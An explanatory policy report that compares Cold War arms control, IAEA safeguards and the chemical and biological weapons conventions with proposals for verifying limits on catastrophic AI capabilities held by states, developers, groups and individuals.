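# Monitoring, verification and diplomacy for dangerous AI capabilities held by many actors

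## The tools of arms control and the AI capabilities in question

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit the weapons they hold against each other. During the cold war, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles, photographed each other's bases from orbit and, later, sent inspectors to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, also checked that countries without nuclear weapons kept their reactors and uranium for civilian use, and it still does. The arrangements between the United States and Russia have largely lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry about China's nuclear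 buildup among the main obstacles to extending it.

Many proposals for limiting AI borrow from this history. They aim to limit catastrophic capabilities, meaning an AI system's ability to cause, or substantially help cause, mass death or comparable harm, for instance through a biological or cyber attack. It is unclear whether the old methods can cope with the number of holders. A holder is any state, company, group or person able to use a given capability without another's permission. Few governments can build a ballistic missile, and a missile stays where its owner puts it. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a set of computer files. Anyone who obtains the files can copy them, and each copy works as well as the original on suitable chips. Tools built for two rivals, or for governments with nuclear industries, would then have to control a capability that thousands of holders could copy and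 run.

### What each tool does

Monitoring means collecting information about what the parties to a rule are doing, and verification means judging from that information whether they keep the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) treats the final judgement as more political than technical, because the data always have gaps and leaders must decide which gaps matter. The United States has accordingly called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident, though not certain, of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat.

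Most agreements begin with declarations, in which the parties report on themselves. Under the New START Treaty, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia each entered their forces in a shared database and notified the other of changes. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Its counting rules treated each bomber as one warhead, whatever its load. Declarations are useful even if a government is tempted to lie. Once it has declared where all its missiles are, a single missile found elsewhere is evidence of a violation, so the other side doesn't have to find the whole hidden stock.

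National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote methods of watching another state. Governments would run these systems with or without a treaty. New START added a promise by each side not to interfere with the other's systems or hide treaty-limited weapons from them, except under the ordinary covers and shelters at missile bases. This tool suits large objects that stay outdoors, such as silos, submarines in port and bombers.

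On-site inspectors can check what satellites miss. New START inspectors could visit operational bases to check the declared numbers of missiles and warheads, and other sites to check stored weapons or confirm that the owner had destroyed or converted old ones. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a longer-running case in which American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Such access also gives inspectors a chance to spy, which makes it hard to negotiate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. The two sides had other disagreements too, and that year's treaty left out underground tests,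 the one category that needed intrusive checks.

Material accounting is the core of safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections for checking that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. As in an audit, the plant operator measures what comes in, what goes out and what remains, and inspectors compare the books with the material itself. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the agency may also start a special inspection when its routine information is not enough. Inspectors mostly take samples, so the method is statistical. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives detection probabilities of 90% for "high" and 20% for "low" levels of checking, with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. The agency also plans for deception, such as a state borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection or replacing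 real fuel assemblies with dummies.

Export controls apply earlier, at the point of purchase. Supplier countries agree to refuse certain sales or attach conditions to them, and the IAEA circulates their common guidelines for nuclear material, equipment and technology. Such controls need a chokepoint, meaning a step or input that most users of a capability need and few suppliers control. They slow a buyer who cannot make the item at home, but do little against one who can or who already has it.

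States use diplomacy both to agree on rules and to keep them working. Washington and Moscow opened a direct hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. Under New START, the two sides exchanged notifications through permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, with more than 1,700 sent in the treaty's first eleven months. A standing commission handled disputes. A side whose plans might look alarming was supposed to explain them in advance. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

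### Checking inside states and checking between them

Panda and McKeon (2026), who both have a background in nuclear policy, argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that nuclear verification has two major forms and that AI thinkers tend to conflate them.

The IAEA carries out intra-state verification, which means checking inside a country that its civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Arms control treaties rely on inter-state verification, in which governments that have agreed on limits check each other's compliance. Inter-state verification has no standard design. Panda and McKeon contrast the very intrusive inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles with the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, which works entirely from a distance. Intra-state verification is far wider in scope. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182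 of the 190 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, and 137 of those had also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

When many actors hold dangerous AI capabilities, checks are needed both within and between states, but those within states matter much more. Companies, criminal groups and private individuals do not sign arms control treaties, and only a government with jurisdiction over them can license them, search their premises or prosecute them. Checks between states are still needed for what governments and the largest developers do, since neither the United States nor China is likely to restrain its own industry for long without evidence about the other's. Daley's test case combines the two. The United States and China would each require advance declaration of any training run above a set size. National law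 would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare those records with inventories of chips and ask for access where they did not match. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

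Only part of the IAEA model carries over to AI. IAEA inspectors check whether a government is diverting its own nuclear material, and they rely on the national accounting system that the government must maintain. With AI, an honest government might not know what a small group on its territory is running. An AI equivalent of IAEA safeguards would therefore have to test governments' competence as well as their honesty. It would also need to offer them something in return. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted safeguards in exchange for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Consent matters all the more because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, the IAEA has no enforcement power of its own.

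### Significant quantities, timely detection and breakout

Safeguards agreements aim for the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in an early IAEA Bulletin article. Both "timely detection" and "significant quantities" are defined numerically.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more) and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors.

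Whether detection is "timely" depends on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The table shows the agency's estimates of conversion time alongside the detection goals in its 2001 glossary. The goals can be longer for states where the agency has found no sign of undeclared activity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
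|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Either of these in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from the start of a violation to a usable capability. The agency's estimates of conversion time cover only part of this. They leave out transporting the material and assembling the device, and they assume that the state already has the necessary plants and has tested the non-nuclear parts. For verification to prevent a weapon, and not merely reveal one, detection and response together must take less time than breakout. Even in the nuclear case, there can be little time to spare. A state holding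 plutonium metal could shape the components between two monthly checks, so it is restrained largely by the prospect of exposure soon afterwards. Low-enriched uranium allows more time, and much of the diplomacy over enrichment has aimed to keep states from enriching beyond that level.

### Compute, weights and copies

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. During training, a large cluster of chips spends weeks or months adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its tasks. Inference is running the finished model. It takes far less compute for one user than training took, though a company serving millions of customers needs a great deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, stresses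 that serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research all use the same chips. Counting chips therefore gives an upper limit on what their owner could do, but does not show how the owner is using them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot recall a downloaded copy, and whoever has one can run it privately or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen data. Fine-tuning costs little and can remove the refusals that the developer built in. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes LaRoche and Panda's argument that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the public release of a capability that people can use and improve. Reactor technology did spread, but no government has released a working warhead to the public.

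The closest equivalent in AI to a significant quantity is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or a size of chip cluster above which a rule applies. The comparison is limited because a compute threshold can become outdated. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA's figures were the same in 2022 as in 2001. But the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, falls as methods improve, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model one year may miss some the next.

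Material accounting works even less well for model weights. An audit can detect diverted plutonium because it is missing from the store, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so an audit finds nothing missing. Losing a few grams of plutonium is also harmless enough to tolerate, whereas the theft of one complete copy of the weights is not, because that copy provides the whole capability.

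### Four kinds of holder

Who can become a holder depends on whether they can train a model, copy one or run one.

- States with money, chips and electricity can do all three. They can build their own data centres, order a domestic company to hand over its weights, or steal a foreign company's. A poorer state may be unable to train a frontier model but can run an open-weight one.
- Large developers train frontier models and hold the weights. They need buildings full of chips and power supplies to match, so they are easy to find, and they have assets and executives within reach of a court.
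- Small organisations, from a university laboratory to a criminal gang, cannot train at the frontier. They need a copy, which they can download if the model is open-weight and otherwise have to steal. After that a few servers will do, and they can rent those.
- Individuals are in much the same position with less hardware. A home computer can run smaller open-weight models, and rented machines can run larger ones.

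A person who uses a chatbot on a company's servers is not a holder in this sense, because the company can refuse a request or close the account. The same person becomes a holder by downloading a model with the same ability. Limits on training apply to states and large developers. Small organisations and individuals never train a frontier model, so controls on them can only target the copy of the model and the hardware that runs it.

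### The conditions that helped the older tools

Cold War arms control was difficult, and Panda and McKeon argue that politics was the main obstacle and technology a lesser one. Where the tools did work, four conditions helped.

1. Few holders. Gan takes from earlier work on cooperation the finding that rivals agree more easily when the players are few and the shared stake is large, and argues that a pause between two leading AI powers would have both features. In the nuclear case the number of holders stayed small. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten states that nonproliferation treaties do not bind to go without nuclear weapons. Two governments can bargain over frontier training, but they cannot bargain with everyone who has downloaded a model.

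2. Scarce and visible inputs. Getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, Baker explains, and uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Large-scale training has some of the same quality, since it needs thousands of specialised chips, and Daley notes that data centres and their power sources are physical structures that others can see. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on such training would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. That conclusion covers the chips and does not extend to the ability of the finished model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the state they inspect, while judging what an AI system can do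 may demand an inspector as capable as the system. Research on reading a model's inner workings does not yet fill the gap, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which finds no method whose results experts would generally accept as conclusive.

3. Slow breakout. Months of conversion time give inspectors a chance to notice and governments a chance to act. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a rival that secretly breaks a pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it starts on the first day. Two years into the pause it needs under six, because both sides have kept adding chips. These numbers rest on assumed growth rates, but the direction follows from any pause that lets hardware accumulate. For someone who copies finished weights there is no training to wait for, and breakout can shrink to the time it takes to transfer the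 files and set up the machines.

4. Parties within reach of punishment. A government that catches another cheating can, in the Congressional Research Service's account, raise the matter privately, change its own forces to cancel the advantage, or in the extreme abandon the treaty. All of these presuppose a known opponent with something to lose. Large AI developers meet that description, and so do states. An anonymous group running a copied model has no treaty to forfeit and may not fear retaliation, which leaves the police of whatever country it happens to be in, if they know it is there.

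## What verification achieved with two parties and with many

Agreements with many parties have mostly been harder to verify than agreements with two, as expected if having few holders makes verification easier. But other differences between the weapons and the treaties explain a good part of the gap.

### Scoring 31 agreements

During a two-day research sprint in April 2026, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how much verification they provide for, using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. *Trust but Quantify* builds the score from six parts. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2.0. The weight is 1.5 for whether inspections happen automatically or a party can delay or refuse them, and also for how many phases of a weapon's life the checks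 cover. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions for national technical means count for less, because the team regards them as supporting verification without verifying anything themselves.

The table gives the scores that the team discusses, alongside the approximate number of parties.

| Agreement | Subject | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | Long-range nuclear weapons | 2, later 5 | 58.69 |
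| New START (2010) | Long-range nuclear weapons | 2 | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Intermediate-range missiles | 2, later the Soviet successor states | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | Iran and six powers | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Observation flights | 34 at its peak | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | Nearly 190 | 18.82 |
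| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity in Antarctica | Over 50 | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | Over 90 | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, though with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention covers some of the most dangerous weapons but scores near the bottom. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, scores above the average for high-risk agreements.

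A score like this makes the judgements behind it explicit, and Miars and colleagues offer an online tool in which users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes. START I provides for so much more checking than the Biological Weapons Convention that hardly any choice of weights would reverse their order. Comparisons between treaties with closer scores are less reliable. For example, the Antarctic Treaty allows on-site inspections of stations, as the Congressional Research Service notes, yet it scores slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The weights also favour treaties between two rivals, which inspect each other. Large treaties tend to use an international inspectorate, and having inspectors who are independent of the parties adds little to the score. Finally, the score is based on a treaty's text rather than what happened under it, so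 New START scores 56.84 even for the years when Russia admitted no American inspectors.

Miars and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. They add that multilateral settings produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation well, because only Iran accepted nuclear limits and inspectors, in return for sanctions relief. It suggests that a strong enough bargain can sometimes replace symmetry, at least when only one country has to be inspected.

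Verification also varies with the date of a treaty. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide, and finds that nearly 40% provide none. The 1990s produced 17 agreements with verified compliance, the 2000s none and the 2010s two. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads had only two parties, the United States and Russia, yet it had no verification provisions and, the Congressional Research Service points out, no agreed definition of the warheads it limited. Tefera and colleagues attribute the decline to politics, arguing that strict verification needs rivals who are highly vulnerable to each other and also trust each other enough to do something about it.

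### Three inspections or seven

The two superpowers had earlier failed to agree on inspections for a nuclear test ban. In 1958, Western and Soviet experts concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. But the instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the usual US figure of 20 visits a year to the idea of sampling 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year.

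The United States then lowered its figure to between eight and ten and later to seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union offered two or three. Daley describes the final numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The original 20 had a statistical rationale, but Daley's description seems right for 1963, since seven visits would not have caught every violation and three might have deterred some.

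A misunderstanding made matters worse in 1962, when the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet side came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections a year, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. In December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the supposed offer, which Kennedy had not made.

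The two sides also disagreed about procedure. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote a joint letter to Khrushchev (*Telegram From the Department of State*, 1963). Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota of inspections first and leave the details for later, but Kennedy and Macmillan thought agreement on a quota was unlikely until both sides had settled how inspectors would work. They suggested a pool of inspections to draw on over several years. A press report from the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the pool at about 30 over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

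In July, Khrushchev withdrew the earlier offer of two or three inspections. He had long said that inspectors would be spies. In his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, he admitted another motive: inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no on-site inspections.

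The treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the open air, which benefited public health, but it did little to slow the development of weapons. The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 1,177 American and Soviet tests from 1964 onwards, about two-thirds of all their tests. Governments could narrow a limit on AI in the same way, by agreeing to restrict the large training runs that others can see and leaving out the copied models that only intrusive checks could find.

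### Missiles under inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at their missile bases only in the late 1980s, and they began with the less important weapons. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. A total ban simplified the inspectors' work, because even one such missile was a violation. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 133 declared Soviet sites and 31 American ones. Within three years the Soviet side had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Over 13 years American inspectors carried out 851 inspections, and inspectors from the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. Some were short-notice inspections, which were limited to 20 a year for each side at first and 10 a year by the end.

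Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in May 2001, although the treaty's ban had no end date. Russia first tested a banned cruise missile in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2014) reports that the Obama administration briefed Congress on its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and announced a violation in 2014. Russia denied the violation and later deployed several battalions with the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

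Baker finds that the strongest verification system of each nuclear type, including this one, has had no known major failure and has detected every known attempt at a serious violation. The INF case shows that detecting a violation may not end it. American intelligence found the missile without inspectors on the ground, but Russia kept it, and the treaty ended eleven years after the first test.

START I and New START were harder to verify because both sides could keep some of the weapons. START I counted each missile as carrying a set number of warheads for its type, while New START counted the warheads actually on it. Inspectors chose a missile at short notice, and the host could cover its warheads but had to leave their number visible, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier. Each side could make 18 inspections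 a year, and both made all 18 in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) counts 35 Russian facilities open to inspection, compared with about 70 under START I.

START I also worked after new parties joined. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing it, leaving nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. The Arms Control Association reports that the three new states joined the treaty, sent their warheads to Russia by 1996 and met their obligations well ahead of the deadline. The treaty worked in this case by reducing the number of holders again, and American money helped to destroy the missiles and bombers the three states had kept.

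New START broke down without any change in the number of parties. The State Department (2025) reports that Russia had failed to allow inspections since 2022, and that in 2023 it also stopped sending notifications and data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the United States could still use national technical means to judge that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. But American analysts knew that arsenal well from decades of inspections, and they would have no such background on a rival's AI programme.

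### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

IAEA safeguards cover far more parties, with 191 states having agreements in force by mid-2025. IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that they spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on the material and buildings that governments had declared, and Baker finds that they repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

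Iraq was the most serious case. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors regularly visited its declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly building plants to enrich uranium, partly with a type of electromagnetic machine that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb. The Gulf War of 1991 interrupted this work. Inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's secret work only after the war, when the ceasefire terms gave them the right to search almost anywhere.

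Governments responded by giving the IAEA new tools. It began to use satellite images and intelligence from member states, and to wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. The 1997 additional protocol also allows visits at short notice. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 such visits that year, with 24 hours' notice or, in some cases, two hours'.

The protocol is voluntary, which leaves gaps. Energy Jobline (2025) reports that, for 31 states without one, the IAEA could conclude that declared material remained in peaceful use in 2024 but could not rule out secret material. Some countries with very little nuclear material still have older agreements that suspend most checks, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them.

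Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The scare in Iraq drove the biggest improvement in safeguards. An AI inspectorate could learn from its early failures in the same way only if the world could survive them.

Later cases had mixed results. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them, and the IAEA confirmed this from production records and the remaining material. In 1992 inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The inspectors were right, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iran, the agency's access has depended on the government's relations with other powers. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many sites, but still needed access to the sites attacked in June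 and to the country's enriched uranium. American and Israeli forces began striking Iran again in February 2026.

### The Khan network

Safeguards agreements bind individual governments, and the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan showed how a supplier could exploit the gaps between these agreements. In the 1970s Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company that worked for the European enrichment industry, and used them to help build Pakistan's bomb. From the 1980s his network sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, relying on businesses and middlemen in Europe, Dubai, Malaysia and elsewhere.

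IAEA accounting was unlikely to detect this trade. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency had no general right to inspect its centrifuge plants. A workshop in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts had no nuclear material to account for. Export controls should have stopped some of the sales, but the network divided its orders among countries, and many of the parts had ordinary industrial uses.

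American and British intelligence services eventually broke the network by watching its members. In October 2003, officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its weapons programme. Khan confessed on television in early 2004 and received a pardon the next day.

The network had sold Libya drawings of a nuclear warhead, and investigators later found digital bomb designs on computers belonging to a Swiss family that had supplied it. These files are the closest nuclear parallel to stolen model weights, because nobody could be sure they had recovered every copy. They were much less useful than weights, though. Libya had the drawings and many of the parts but never got a working enrichment plant.

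### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and has 193 parties. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), watched eight countries destroy some 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023. Destroying the declared stocks was slow and expensive, but the inspectors knew what to look for.

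Civilian industry was harder to verify, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into plastics, pesticides and medicines. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to how directly they serve as weapons and how much industry uses them. Companies that make or use more than certain amounts report to their governments, which report to the OPCW. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, and inspectors visit about 240 in a normal year. That averages about one visit per plant every twenty years, though inspectors go more often to plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals.

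Under the convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, including at undeclared sites. The accused government cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. But no party demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments seem to have feared exposing their intelligence sources, provoking a challenge in return, or accusing a neighbour and finding nothing.

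Syria tested the system most severely. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to strike. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and surrendered them during a civil war, a considerable achievement for the inspectors. But the declaration was incomplete, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks after the country joined. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons. A year later, a Soviet-designed nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, still place this convention among the most effective arms control agreements. They treat success as a matter of degree, and a few governments are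 responsible for the use that has occurred.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly as many parties but no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Since 1987 the parties have also exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many do not submit them and nobody checks the contents.

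The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the treaty's official texts, broke the treaty from the beginning. Using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

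Inspectors might not have found it sooner, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a culture long before inspectors arrive. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had far more intrusive powers in Iraq than any treaty offers, and it still took them four years to make the government admit to an offensive biological programme. Their best evidence came from suppliers, whose records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, much more than its hospitals could use. Even in biology, some purchases were large enough to reveal a government's weapons programme, but a small group would not need to buy on that scale.

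From 1995 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. Supporters did not expect the protocol to catch everyone, but they thought visits would make a large programme harder to hide and governments would at least have to explain activities that looked suspicious. The Soviet programme gives some support to both sides. A visit to one building could easily have missed the programme, but the state would have had to keep up a false story at dozens of sites.

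### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, ran biological and chemical weapons programmes in the early 1990s. It had money and trained scientists but no state backing.

The sect's biological attacks failed. In 1990 members used vehicles to spray what they believed was botulinum toxin, with no known casualties. In 1993 they released anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbours complained of a foul smell, but nobody fell ill, and genetic tests later showed that the sect had used a harmless vaccine strain. The attacks failed because the sect chose the wrong organism and handled it badly, not because inspectors or police stopped them.

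The sect had more success with chemical weapons. It bought ingredients through front companies and built a plant near Mount Fuji to make sarin by the tonne. The plant never worked properly, but members made smaller amounts in a laboratory. In June 1994 they released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. On 20 March 1995 they punctured bags of it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 and injuring thousands. Many more would have died if the sarin had been purer and the method of release less crude.

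Several institutions might have stopped the sect. Japan belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty assigned no one to check for violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and even if it had been, it would have relied on Japan to declare plants that Japan did not know about. A Senate investigation later that year found that American intelligence agencies had paid the sect almost no attention before the attack.

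The Japanese police had the best chance. They knew of complaints about fumes near the sect's buildings, and in late 1994 they found chemical traces of sarin in soil nearby. But after the Matsumoto attack they had focused on an innocent local resident, and they were wary of confronting an organisation with the legal protections of a religion. When a newspaper reported the soil traces on 1 January 1995, the sect destroyed most of its stock. It attacked the subway two days before a planned police raid.

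Such a group can also come from inside a legitimate programme. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. If so, the sender had a lethal strain and long experience in growing it, both of which Aum lacked.

### Resolution 1540

In April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, the main international rule on weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for dangerous materials, protect them, and control their movement across borders.

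The resolution binds all members of the United Nations, including those that never joined the treaties, so it did not need nearly 200 governments to sign. Many of them disliked having 15 countries legislate for the rest. Checking compliance is still a problem. A committee collects national reports, compares them with a list of requirements and matches governments that need help with others that can provide it. It cannot inspect a laboratory or punish a government that does nothing. Almost every state has reported at least once, but a report may describe a law that no one enforces.

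The resolution already covers a group that uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, since making the weapon is illegal whatever the tool. It does not require states to control the model. A similar rule for catastrophic AI capabilities would have the same weakness, because a group could choose to operate in the country where the fewest police would understand what it was doing.

### What the number of parties explains

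The chemical and biological weapons conventions have almost the same membership, but only the chemical one has inspectors, so the number of parties cannot explain the difference. Inspections also don't simply become rarer as more countries join a regime. New START allowed about one inspection a year for every two Russian sites, the IAEA carries out more than two verification activities per site, and the OPCW inspects about one industrial plant in twenty. The comparison is rough because these visits differ in length and depth, but coverage seems to depend more on the number of places where someone could make a weapon than on the number of parties to a treaty.

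The number of signatories matters more for reaching an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre point out that during the cold war the two superpowers could settle most terms between themselves and bring others along, even for treaties that many states later joined. They think AI is too widely available for a regime that tries to prevent its spread, but they include limits on computing hardware among the possible ways to verify narrower military agreements.

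Dual-use equipment makes inspection harder even when every party has signed, because an inspector who finds a fermenter, unlike one who finds a banned missile, still has to work out what its owner intends to do with it. Miars and colleagues expect AI rules to rely mainly on reporting and on checks triggered by particular events, because deep access to systems and training data would be hard to obtain. That may be realistic, but they also identify depth of access as one of the features that matter most when parties are likely to cheat, and reporting without it has achieved little under the Biological Weapons Convention.

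Military value also complicates the comparison. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states have been much more willing to give up chemical weapons than nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible, because chemical weapons are less useful to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention may therefore get some credit for restraint that armies would have shown anyway. Governments that see AI as the key to military and economic power are unlikely to accept limits on it as readily.

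Differences in how hard the weapons were to make may distort the verification record more than anything else. Nuclear safeguards look good partly because building a bomb takes years of industrial work, which gave spies and customs officers time to notice what inspectors had missed. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and Japan's police missed the sect's anthrax programme entirely, so it was the sect's incompetence that protected the people of Tokyo in 1993. An AI system able to correct a novice's mistakes would remove that protection, and past attacks would then be a poor guide to how many to expect.

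## How detection and deterrence change as the number of holders grows

Controls that stop most attempts to cause a catastrophe may be good enough when two governments hold a capability, but almost worthless when a thousand groups do. The calculation below shows how fast the share of attempts that controls must stop rises with the number of holders. Its inputs are illustrative, because nobody has reliable estimates of how often holders would make such attempts.

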